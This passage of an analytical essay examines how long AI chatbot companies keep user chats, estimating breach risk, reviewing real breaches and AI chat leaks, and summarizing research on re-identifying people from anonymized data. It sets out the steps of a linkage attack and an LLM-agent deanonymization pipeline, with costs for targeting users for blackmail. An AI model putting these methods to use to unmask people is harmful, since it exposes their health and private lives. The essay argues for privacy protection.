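By the same figures, a chat has about a 0.16% chance of leaking if the company keeps it for 30 days and a nearly 10% chance if it keeps it for five years. In the earlier example of the baker's message about dialysis, the chance of a leak was 2% for the whole time the company held the message. If the chance were instead 2% a year for five years, her expected loss would rise from 40 cents to about $1.90, and the company's from 6 cents to 29 cents. The company expected to gain only 20 cents from training on the message, so it would do better to delete it. A company that keeps such chats for five years must think they are worth more than in this example,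 or that a breach is less likely or would cost it less.

Longer retention adds chats much faster than it adds people. Suppose the million daily chats come from five million regular users, and each year a fifth of them leave and new users replace them. A 30-day store would cover about 5.1 million people, with six chats each. A five-year store would cover ten million people, with about 180 chats each. Half of those people would have stopped using the service, and some would have forgotten that the company had their chats.

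### What the formula leaves out

A breach may expose only part of a store. If the company moves chats to a separate archive after a month and protects the archive with different passwords, a hacker who gets into the live system takes 30 million chats however long the company keeps them. Encryption also helps, since stolen files are useless without the key. It does little against a thief who logs in with an employee's password, because the system decrypts the files for any authorized user.

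The formula also gives old and new chats equal weight. A card number is useless to thieves once the card expires, but a date of birth stays useful because it never changes. If the harm a leaked chat could do halved every year, five-year retention would multiply the expected harm by about 17.5 instead of 61. But some chats become more sensitive. For example, a student's rude joke about a politician may do her no harm when she makes it but lose her a job in his office four years later.

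λ may also depend on T, because a bigger archive is a more tempting target. If keeping five years of chats raised the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 3%, expected exposure would be about 55 million chats a year, or 91 times that of the 30-day store. But a company might spend more on protecting a bigger archive, which would lower λ.

The 2% is a guess. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC (2026), reported in October that the number of large breaches was still rising, but a count of breaches does not show how likely any particular company is to have one.

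### Old records in recent breaches

Retention most clearly caused the harm when a company had no reason to keep the stolen data, as with the test database that Digi forgot to delete.

Tea is an American app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. New users had to submit a selfie and, until 2023, an identity document to show that they were women. The app's privacy policy said it would delete these pictures immediately after verification, according to National Law Review. In July 2025 someone got into an old storage system and took about 72,000 images from before February 2024. Tea acknowledged that about 13,000 of them were verification selfies, some showing an identity document. People then used location data attached to the photos to map members' whereabouts, the law firm Finnegan reports.

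If Tea had kept its promise, the thief would have found no verification pictures. The company said it kept the data to meet legal duties concerning cyberbullying, but Red Hot Cyber's *Tea Dating App Data Breach* points out that Tea's privacy policy did not mention this purpose. Researchers later found that more than 1.1 million private messages, dating from 2023 up to the time of the breach, were also exposed. Weak security would have exposed the recent messages even if Tea had deleted old ones promptly.

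The Australian lender Latitude Financial lost far more old data. In March 2023 hackers took over 14 million of its customer records. SoS-VO's *Latitude Financial Admits Breach Impacted Millions* gives enough detail to estimate their age:

| Stolen records | Number | Share about ten years old or more |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's licence numbers | 7.9 million | 60% |
| Other customer records, dating back to 2005 | 6.1 million | 94% |

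About 10.5 million of the 14 million records were roughly ten or more years old. Many were still useful to a thief because they contained names and dates of birth.

Latitude argued that Australia's law against money laundering requires lenders to keep such records for seven years, according to the law firm Macpherson Kelley. That requirement alone does not explain why Latitude still had records from before 2013. If the seven years start only when a customer leaves, Latitude could have had good reason to keep the old records of long-standing borrowers, but it would have needed millions of such borrowers to explain the number of old records. A ten-year limit would have kept about three quarters of the records from the hackers, but the other 3.5 million would still have leaked.

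### What regulators found about retention

Official findings on the PowerSchool breach are firmer. PowerSchool is an American company whose software stores student records for schools. In 2024 a hacker used stolen login details to copy records on about 5.2 million Canadians, 3.86 million of them in Ontario. According to Global News' *PowerSchool breach shows need for bringing school boards in line*, the Peel school board had data going back to 1965 and the Toronto board had data from 1985.

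In this case, longer retention mainly increased the number of people exposed. Suppose a school board takes in the same number of pupils every year and each stays for 13 years. If it has kept every record since 1965, it holds records for about 60 years of intake instead of the 13 it would hold if it kept only current pupils' records, or 4.6 times as many people.

Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, found that some institutions had kept personal information "far longer than necessary" because they had no proper retention schedules and did not regularly purge old records. In her report, quoted by CP24 (2025), she said this exposed "massive volumes of personal data" and increased the risk of significant harm.

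Kosseim also blamed the boards for collecting data they never needed, a problem that shorter retention would only partly have fixed. The law firm Lerners' *IPC Rules* lists health card and social insurance numbers among the sensitive data involved, much of which the boards had no legal authority or need to collect. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the breach included the health plan numbers of 244,917 current and former students. The province's commissioner concluded that the education department had no authority to collect or keep these numbers (Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC, *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026).

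Weak security let the hacker in. Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner criticized schools for not monitoring PowerSchool's use of multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. The schools had also let PowerSchool's support staff keep remote access for longer than they needed to fix particular faults. No retention schedule would have protected current pupils' data, but the hacker got many former pupils' data only because the schools still had it.

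New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, found that Manage My Health, a website where patients can see their medical records, broke the rule on how long organizations may keep health data. Hackers broke into the site in December 2025 and stole documents belonging to about 100,000 people. The company waited until an account had been inactive for 24 months before asking whether the patient still wanted it, which Webster found too long (News Wire's *Manage My Health breached privacy rules, final report finds* (2026)). His office generally expects organizations to ask after 12 months, unless a law or specific reason requires them to keep the account (LiveNews.co.nz's *Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies* (2026)). By the same arithmetic as for chats, asking after 12 months instead of 24, and deleting the accounts nobody wants, would roughly halve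 the number of abandoned accounts waiting to be checked.

A shorter wait would not have helped patients who had no account. Manage My Health's software had imported hospital records for some of them by matching against data it held for other services. Webster found "clearly no valid purpose" for importing records that the patients could not see. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner (2026) also found that both the company and Health NZ, the public health service, had not protected the data well enough.

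The case also shows that people are hard to warn about a breach when they do not know that an organisation holds their data. Manage My Health had no contact details for about 47,000 of the people affected. Health NZ notified 19,497 of them, but more than 27,000 may still not know that somebody stole their medical documents.

The role of retention is still unclear in another large Australian case, the 2022 breach at the telecoms company Optus, which affected about 9.5 million current, former and prospective customers. The presence of former customers suggests that retention made the breach larger, but the regulator's lawsuit, filed in August 2025, alleges that Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data (Pollock, 2025, *OAIC takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach*). A court is not due to hear the case until 2027, according to Mondaq.

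### Exposures of AI chats

Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early 2026, a security researcher who goes by Harry found that its operators had misconfigured its database, exposing users' conversations to outsiders. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that people had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and how to make methamphetamine. Harry said he had been able to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

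The open database would have exposed the newest messages under any retention period, but a shorter period could have greatly reduced the total. If the 300 million messages had built up evenly over two years, a 30-day limit would have left about 12 million. The leak also involved a copy that the model developers did not control, so the app could have exposed the messages of a user who chose Claude even if she had read Anthropic's retention terms carefully.

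That October, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected online data store belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). The exposed files also included business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider opened the files, so they may not have been stolen.

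Prompts can also leak soon after a user sends them. Between July and November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a different fake secret, such as a password or a web address, and Moore controlled the systems where anyone would try to use it. Because he sent each secret only once, to one provider, any attempt to use it revealed where it had leaked. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, Moore found that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it and that resellers of AI services were logging prompts.

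The simple formula leaves out new chats that an unnoticed hacker can copy as they arrive. If he stays for D days, he can take r × (T + D) records. The hacker at Illuminate Education stayed for 13 days. At the invented company, 13 days would raise the loss from 30 million chats to 43 million under 30-day retention, and from 1,825 million to 1,838 million under five-year retention. The five-year breach would then be about 43 times as large as the 30-day one, instead of 61 times. Deleting old chats still prevents most of the loss, but no retention period protects what users write while the hacker has access.

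Some exposures involve no break-in. *Privacy Nightmare* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hundreds of Claude conversations turned up in Google searches in July 2026 because users had created public links to them and Google had indexed the pages. Links that expired after a few weeks would have limited the damage, even if Anthropic had kept the original chats for five years.

### Whether training data has leaked

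None of these breaches is publicly known to have involved data kept specifically to train AI. Latitude cited the law on money laundering as its reason for keeping data, and Tea cited cyberbullying. Some of the Canadian institutions had no proper schedule for deleting records.

This is only modestly reassuring. Anthropic began keeping consumers' chats for five years in August 2025, so even the oldest chats kept under that rule are less than a year and a half old. A company that lost a training archive might also describe it only as customer data, so outsiders would not know why it had kept the records.

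Longer retention also enlarges breaches of training archives, because a thief can take an old record whatever the company kept it for. If the company has removed names and account details, the archives may be somewhat safer than Latitude's files, depending on how easily someone could work out who the chats are about. Engineers may make the archives less safe by copying them to many machines for experiments.

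### Insiders and governments

An employee who misuses customer data may look up just one person, perhaps a neighbour or a former partner. Australia's privacy commissioner ordered American Express Australia to compensate a customer because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent unauthorized access by employees, according to Bright Law's *Privacy update June 2026* (2026). Digital Watch's *OAIC finds American Express breached privacy rules* reports that the regulator published only a summary of the decision after considering confidentiality claims and the possible harm from disclosing sensitive information.

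The longer a company keeps chats, the more of a person's past an employee with access can read. If someone writes to a chatbot every five days, the company will have six of their chats on file if it keeps them for 30 days, and 365 if it keeps them for five years. The risk also grows with the number of employees who have access, which reached 30,000 for Amazon's Alexa recordings.

Courts and the police may also want a particular person's chats. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warns that conversations can be revealed in legal proceedings, and that employers may see them through workplace tools. Suppose the bakery burns down in March 2027, and by December the police suspect the baker of starting the fire for the insurance money. If the chatbot company deletes chats after 30 days, it will have none from before the fire. If it keeps them for five years, a court could order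 it to hand over her questions about debts and insurance, possibly along with her message about dialysis.

The archive could also support her account if she had spent that evening asking the chatbot how to fix her oven. But she could have kept a copy of that conversation herself, whereas she has no say over what the company stores about everyone else.

Better security reduces the risk from hackers and dishonest employees, but it does not protect chats from a valid court order. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million chats in the newspapers' lawsuit. A court can order a company to produce any stored chat that the company can still read. The company can avoid this by deleting chats or by encrypting them with keys that only the users hold, but then it cannot train on them either.

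## How retained data is traced back to people

Some AI companies remove the link between users' accounts and the data they keep for training. A reader can still identify the writer if the details in the text fit only one person. For example, anyone who knows which village the baker's message came from could identify the baker.

### How few details single out one person

Bits measure how much a detail narrows the group of people a record could describe. Each bit halves the group. The United States has about 340 million people, so 28 bits narrow that population to little more than one person. A detail shared by one in N people supplies log₂(N) bits, and the bits from independent details add up.

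The table applies this to three details that many organizations record. It uses a lifespan of 78 years and an average of 9,330 people per US zip code, both round figures from *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (2018).

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 28,470 (78 years of 365 days) | 14.8 |
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Postal code | About 36,400 (340 million ÷ 9,330) | 15.2 |
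| All three | | 31.0 |

The three details supply nearly three bits more than the search needs. They still don't single out everyone, because two neighbours can share a birth date by chance. There are 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that none of a person's 9,329 neighbours has the same one is

(1 − 1/56,940)^9,329 ≈ 85%

This assumes that people are spread evenly over birth dates, ages and postal codes, and that the three details are independent. Neither assumption is quite true. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, which calculates a total of 29.7 bits, notes that more babies are boys but women live longer. Most Americans also live in postal codes with more people than average, where residents more often share all three details with someone else. With 30,000 residents, the same formula gives 59%.

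Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of date of birth, sex and postal code was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. The figure fell to 53% when the town replaced the postal code, and to 18% when the county did. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and got 63% for the combination with postal code.

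Unusual details can identify a person even without an age or address. Suppose a country of 340 million people has 30,000 bakery owners, and one in 1,000 of them is on dialysis. A message from a bakery owner who mentions her dialysis would then narrow the search to about 30 people. The name of her village would probably identify her.

### How a linkage attack works

A unique record is still nameless until somebody connects it to a source that has names. This is called a linkage attack. Sweeney's best-known example, recounted on her project's page *How unique am I?*, exposed the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. It took four steps:

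1. She started with hospital records that had no names but did include each patient's date of birth, sex and postal code.
2. She looked for a public list with the same three details and names. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost her $20 and came on two diskettes.
3. She matched the two sources on the details they shared.
4. Where one voter fitted one hospital record, she could attach the voter's name to the diagnoses and treatments in it.

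The last step can go wrong because someone who isn't on the voter list may also match. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) calculated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the hospital records had also included Weld's number of children (five), the chance would have been 99.8%.

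Sweeney later tried the method on volunteers who had put their genetic data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of the 1,130 profiles her team reviewed included all three details, and that she matched 241 of those (42%) to names. The project that held the data confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as matches.

### Film ratings and phone locations

The details that identify someone don't have to be demographic. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an acquaintance would need to know to find a subscriber's record. They took a few ratings and dates from a record, made them less accurate, and had a program search all the subscribers for the best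 match. The program gave more weight to obscure films, which fewer people have rated, and accepted a match only if it scored well ahead of the runner-up.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of them.

Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings on the film site IMDb to try to identify real people. They tested only a few dozen users, because the site restricted automated copying, and found two very strong matches. One man's private ratings gave strong hints about his politics and religion. The two matches prove that the attack can work on real people, but not how often it would.

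Phone locations are just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of data on 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them, even though the data recorded only the hour and the nearest antenna. By their formula, making the data ten times coarser would reduce the share singled out by only about a fifth. An attacker would still need to learn four of a person's places and times from another source, such as dated photographs.

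### Language models as investigators

These attacks matched records using fields that both datasets contained, such as birth dates or ratings. A chat has no such fields, so someone had to read it and follow up the clues, which was too expensive for ordinary targets.

Language models can search text for clues about who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes profiling, which infers a writer's traits, from attribution, which picks the likeliest author from a set of candidates. Models were good at profiling first. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system by Du and colleagues extracted personal traits from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. The paper then tests whether models can go on to identify the person.

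Researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. Then an AI agent with web search tried to identify each person. It correctly named 67% of the users, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment started from known people and looked for their pseudonymous accounts, as a stalker or an employer might. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system had to find the right account among about 89,000:

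1. A model summarized what each account revealed about its owner.
2. The system converted the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries had similar numbers, and picked the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score, so that the attacker could discard weak matches.

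When Lermen and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of matches were right, the system still found 45% of the people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. A larger pool of accounts gave limited protection. With 90% of matches right, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these targets were easier than most. People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying to hide, and they may share more details elsewhere. Every LinkedIn profile also had a matching account, which a real attacker could not assume. The models may have been trained on some of the posts, but they did better with more reasoning effort, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the results.

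### Chat logs and scraped text

Anthropic's interview data has provided the closest thing to a public test of a company's de-identified conversations. In December 2025, the company removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews and published them. In the interviews, an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools and web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. In some cases the work identified the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent suggested names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they had no list of participants to check against.

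In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided that problem by having a model write fictional interviews with 822 real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The model based each interview on facts from the person's web pages. Wen and Li then removed the names and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the speakers. The five best configurations each correctly identified 47% to 48% of them.

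Publishers of real chatbot logs have commonly used software that finds and masks names and similar identifiers. Wen and Li also tested such software on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. On average, the models' success fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned together with a project and a period of years. The software would likewise leave "bakery" and "dialysis" in the baker's message, because they are not names.

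Replacing the true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate to 34%. But it makes the text untrue, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. OpenAI's steps to reduce personal information in its training data protect users more if they address combinations of details that could identify someone, rather than mostly names and numbers.

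Records of what people look up online can be as revealing as what they write. According to Rocher and colleagues, journalists in 2016 identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million Germans and uncovered medical information and sexual preferences.

Text scraped from the web raises a different problem because much of it still has names attached, so it can serve the same purpose as the voter list in a linkage attack. Suppose an AI company holds the baker's unlinked chat and a scraped copy of her 2019 blog post, which gives her name and describes her shop. A thief who copied both archives would have the two records needed to connect the chat to her name. If she had since taken the post down, the company's copy might be one of the few left.

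Wen and Li found evidence that training sets contain this kind of material. Three models could name 15% to 28% of the speakers without searching the web, so they must have learned enough about those people in training to recognize them from a description. Anyone can download these three models and run them privately, where no provider can block such requests.

### Why a longer history is easier to trace

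Lermen and colleagues measured how much a longer comment history helps in tracing film fans on Reddit. They split each user's comments into two sets, one from the main film forum and one from smaller film forums, and tried to match the sets using only the user's opinions of films. With 90% of their matches correct, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

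A longer archive makes a user easier to identify because small details add up. Suppose one chat in ten reveals something new about the writer that halves the number of people she could be, which is one bit of information. If she writes every five days, a 30-day archive holds six chats and supplies 0.6 bits on average, while a five-year archive holds 365 chats and supplies about 36 bits, more than enough to pick out anybody in the country. Real details overlap, so the true total would be lower, but the difference between the two archives is very large.

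This assumes that the archive keeps each person's chats together, as a pseudonymized archive does if each user has a single code. Separating every chat from the others protects users much better, but the company loses any pattern that runs across a user's conversations.

Even then, someone might be able to piece together a history from its contents. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and mixed the later parts with those of 5,000 other people. Their system matched about a third of the users to their own later comments, at 99% precision. However, each part could contain hundreds of comments, and a single chat about oven temperatures gives a model far less information.

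### Why anonymity can expire

A company usually decides whether a record is anonymous when it stores the record, but methods developed later can make that decision wrong. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* used machine learning on an American health survey from 2003 and 2004, from which the publishers had removed protected health information. Using demographic details and movement patterns from some days of the week, the program matched about 94% of the adults to their own records from other days. When the only demographic details were age and sex, it matched 32%. The program did not supply names, but someone who already had a named person's movement data could use the same technique to find that person's record.

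Language models have improved much faster. On the 143 interviews, before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the speakers with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest effort. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. Still, a company that tested its archive against such a model in 2025 would have badly underestimated the risk a year later, and under a five-year retention period it would still hold most of that archive.

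Records can also become identifiable even if methods don't improve, because more information appears elsewhere. If a local newspaper profiles the baker in 2029 and mentions her kidney transplant, someone could use the article to link her name to a chat from 2026.

European law partly accounts for this by requiring a company to consider both the technology available at the time and technological developments when it decides whether data is anonymous (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*). A company that keeps chats for five years therefore can't settle the question just once, when it removes the account details. And if a search costs only a few dollars, it is hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try it.

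Deleting the archive on schedule ends the risk only for copies the company controls. Someone who stole the archive in 2026 could keep it and use the models available in 2030 to try to identify the people in it.

### Whether the published attacks were too easy

Critics of re-identification research have long argued that it relies on favourable datasets. Some say the datasets are too small, and that people who look unique in them should blend into a larger one. Khaled El Emam estimated that knowing where someone was at four different times would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million.

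Larger datasets make people harder to single out, but much less than the critics claimed. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this on the phone locations of a million people and found that four points singled out 98% of them. Using a model based on the same data, they estimated 93% for 60 million people. A mathematical lower bound, which needs fewer assumptions, was 22%. They also tried El Emam's method on data where they knew the answer. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real figure was about 70%.

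An attacker can often tell a correct match from a coincidental one, even when the published dataset is incomplete. Rocher and colleagues built a model that estimates, from a sample, how likely a person is to be the only one in the whole population with certain details. They trained it on 1% of an American population, and among the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not. They also estimated that 15 demographic details would single out 99.98% of people in Massachusetts.

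The critics have a stronger case about which people researchers choose to study. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out about 75% of people in Shenzhen, where many used their phones less than Americans do. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* found that the average risk of matching genomes to photographs was low in practice. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

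The recent experiments with language models show the same dependence on the choice of people.

| Material | People | Correctly named | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn pages (Lermen and colleagues) | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Invented interviews with people who had publicized themselves (Wen and Li) | 822 | 47–48% for the best models | 89–97% for confident answers by six configurations |
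| Real interviews with scientists who described past research (Lermen and colleagues) | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| All the real interviews Anthropic published (Wen and Li) | 1,250 | 3.4% | Not known |

The last row is the best guide to ordinary users, because nobody picked those people for being easy to find. Wen and Li counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four attempts, which left 43 people. The figure could understate what a determined attacker would find, since they used a fairly small model, GPT-5.4-mini. It could also overstate the risk for chats in general, because the interviewer asked people about their work, and work leaves public traces. In the invented interviews, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors on average, but only 6% of the actors.

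So most single conversations probably can't be traced today, and the headline rates of 50% or more don't apply to a typical user. But if a thief had the chats of a million users and the same 3.4% rate held, he could name 34,000 of them. He could also have a model pick out the 10,000 users with the most damaging secrets and search only for them, for $10,000 to $40,000. At 3.4%, he would find 340, for roughly $30 to $120 each, which could be worthwhile for blackmail.

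Some of his names would be wrong. In Wen and Li's tests, when a model had the right name in its search results but didn't give it, it named the wrong person about four times in five. A healthy woman who runs a bakery two villages away could find that her insurer thinks she is on dialysis.

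## The case for keeping data, and ways to train with less

When a company deletes old chats, it protects the people who wrote them but loses evidence of how its models behave, along with records that might later be useful. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) argues that developers may need to keep training data for such reasons, and that rigid deletion could stop them from correcting harmful results. The Centre is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton, which funds it together with more than 85 member companies and other supporters. Many of its members would presumably gain from looser limits, so its arguments need checking, but some of them are good.

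### How much data each reason requires

Testing a model for bias takes little data. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives wrong answers more often to people who write in Welsh. With about 1,000 Welsh chats, it could measure the error rate to within roughly three percentage points, so it could check ten groups with 10,000 chats. It would have to pick the chats by group, because if one chat in 1,000 is in Welsh, a random sample would need about a million chats to include 1,000 Welsh ones. It could also replace the sample every year, since recent chats better reflect current use.

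Correcting a bias can require more data, and more sensitive data. For example, the Centre says the developer of a hiring tool may need to know applicants' race, gender and education to make sure the tool treats them fairly. That is a good reason to keep such details about a well-chosen sample of people in a restricted archive, but not to keep everybody's records.

An auditor may want to repeat a model's training exactly, which requires keeping the whole dataset for as long as the model is in use. Most audit questions can be answered with less data. If one chat in 1,000 contains health data, an auditor who reads 3,000 random chats has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. A sample cannot show whether the baker's own message was in the dataset. The company could check using a list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each chat, but only if she still had the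 exact text.

A developer can let others audit its training data when the text is public, but no company could responsibly publish its users' chats for this purpose. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model from Swiss universities and research centres. Its developers published copies of the model from different stages of training and the scripts that prepared its training data.

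Detecting slow-moving abuse is a stronger reason for keeping private chats. A scammer might ask a chatbot for one affectionate message a week to the same victim. A company that deletes all chats after a month would see only four or five of these requests, perhaps too few to look suspicious. It could keep more from suspicious accounts and less from everyone else, as Anthropic does with flagged chats and safety scores. But a score records only what the company already knew to look for. If investigators discover a new kind of fraud in 2028, they may need the original chats from 2027 to find earlier victims. This could justify keeping chats for perhaps a year in an archive that only safety staff can open, but it doesn't justify training on them.

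Medicine provides the best examples of uses that nobody foresaw. The Centre points out that old patient records may eventually reveal patterns that help doctors detect a disease earlier. A sample is a bad substitute for the full set of records, because a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would appear in about 1,000 of ten million patients' records but in only 10 records of a 1% sample. Researchers may also need records that follow the same patients for decades.

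Hospitals already have reasons to keep such records, and a research committee can decide who uses them and for what. Regulators still set limits. According to the Centre, the French regulator CNIL refused a drug company's request for the records of every active patient at the medical centres taking part in a prostate cancer study, because most of those patients did not have the disease.

Any record might turn out to be useful, so if unforeseen uses were enough to justify keeping data, nobody would ever have to delete anything. The Centre does not argue for keeping everything, and accepts that the law prevents "just in case" processing.

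### The Centre's necessity test

To decide how much data an AI system needs, the Centre proposes five steps:

1. Define the system's purpose and how the company will measure success.
2. Consider less intrusive methods, such as smaller samples or synthetic data, and explain why they would not be enough.
3. Show that the amount of data is necessary, by checking how the system performs with less and whether adding more still brings a proportionate improvement.
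4. Keep the data only for as long as the system needs it, and plan how to delete or anonymize it.
5. Decide who is responsible for the assessment, and review it as the model changes.

The third step is hard because a company would have to train on smaller amounts of data and compare the results. Few companies are likely to have done this before setting a retention period.

The fourth is much easier to satisfy, because the Centre lists retraining as a possible justification for keeping data, and a developer that keeps releasing models can always cite it. The paper also argues that developers may need to reuse the same training data to guard against bias and preserve a model's quality, yet its list of protective measures includes keeping as little training data as possible once training ends. The company carries out the test itself, so the result depends on whether anyone outside can check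 it.

### What each method reduces

The second step is to consider alternatives, and engineers have several. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys data minimization methods in machine learning and sorts them partly by who could still get at the data. Some methods protect people from the company that collects the data, some from a thief who breaks into its storage, and some only from someone who queries the finished model.

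The table follows their survey, except for the rows on early stopping and the rolling window, which apply the same distinctions to two ways of limiting an archive.

| Method | Data collected | Data stored | What can leak from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping collection early | Less | Less | Nothing about people whose data the company never collected |
| Pruning and removing duplicates | No change | Less, if the company deletes the full set | Less about removed records, possibly more about the rest |
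| Rolling window | No change | Less | No change |
| Federated learning | Model updates instead of records | Less | No change, unless combined with other methods |
| Differential privacy during central training | No change, or more | No change, or more | Much less |
| Differential privacy on the user's device | Only altered data | Only altered data | Less |
| Synthetic data | No change | Less, if the company deletes the originals | Often less, but with no guarantee |

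A company can use differential privacy during central training, or use synthetic data, and still keep every original chat, so neither method does much to address a long retention period.

### Stopping when the learning curve flattens

A learning curve shows how a model's errors fall as it trains on more data. Suppose the oven shop finds that its support model gives wrong answers at a rate of

error = 4% + 160%/√n

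where n is the number of chats it trains on. The 4% stands for questions that the model would get wrong however many chats it had.

| Chats | Wrong answers | Improvement per 1,000 extra chats since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | |
| 400 | 12% | 27 points |
| 1,600 | 8% | 3.3 points |
| 6,400 | 6% | 0.4 points |
| 25,600 | 5% | 0.05 points |

If the shop decides to stop once another 1,000 chats would lower the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, it will stop at about 8,600 chats, with 5.7% of answers wrong. Using all 20,000 of its relevant chats would bring the rate down to 5.1%. The shop has to judge whether that 0.6-point gain justifies keeping another 11,400 chats.

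A company does not know the curve in advance. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, built a system that estimates it while collecting data. The system gathers a small batch, trains a model on samples of increasing size and fits a curve to the results. The curve has an initial stretch where the model has too little data, a stretch of steady improvement, and a flat end. The system stops collecting when the estimated slope falls below a threshold.

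On one set of ratings of local businesses, the method stopped after collecting about 41% of the available data. A program given all the true results would have stopped at 42%. A commonly used method that fits a single curve continued to 62%, because its curve predicted steady improvement where the results had levelled off. A company that uses the wrong curve can therefore conclude that it needs about 50% more data than it does.

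Stopping early can fail people in small groups, because the average error flattens long before theirs does. Suppose 1% of the oven shop's customers write in Welsh, and only Welsh chats help the model answer them. When the shop stops at 8,600 chats, 86 of them are in Welsh, and by the same formula the model gets 21% of Welsh questions wrong. The shop could keep collecting only Welsh chats, but those customers would then give up more privacy than others. Shanmugam and colleagues found a similar problem when they let a program choose the most informative data, because the program took a large share of that data from a few users.

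A general-purpose model's learning curve differs from task to task. More data may no longer improve the emails it writes but still improve its answers about kidney disease. A developer that wants more data can nearly always find a task where it would help.

### Removing records and details

Most companies have already collected their archives, so they need to know how much they can delete. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on a bank's telemarketing records that deleted individual details, such as one customer's age and another's account balance. A program tried many combinations of deletions and chose those that worked best. A simple prediction model lost 2% of its accuracy with 18.75% of the details left, and 5% with 6.25% left.

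Shrinking a dataset did not always make it much safer. In a second test, on images of handwritten digits, an attacker could still match almost every record to its original after most of the programs had deleted about 80% of the data. This was a severe test, because the attacker already had the complete originals. Deleting whole records at random protected privacy better, since nobody can identify a deleted record. Ganesh and colleagues also more than halved the risk, for the same loss of accuracy, by having the program remove the most distinctive details first.

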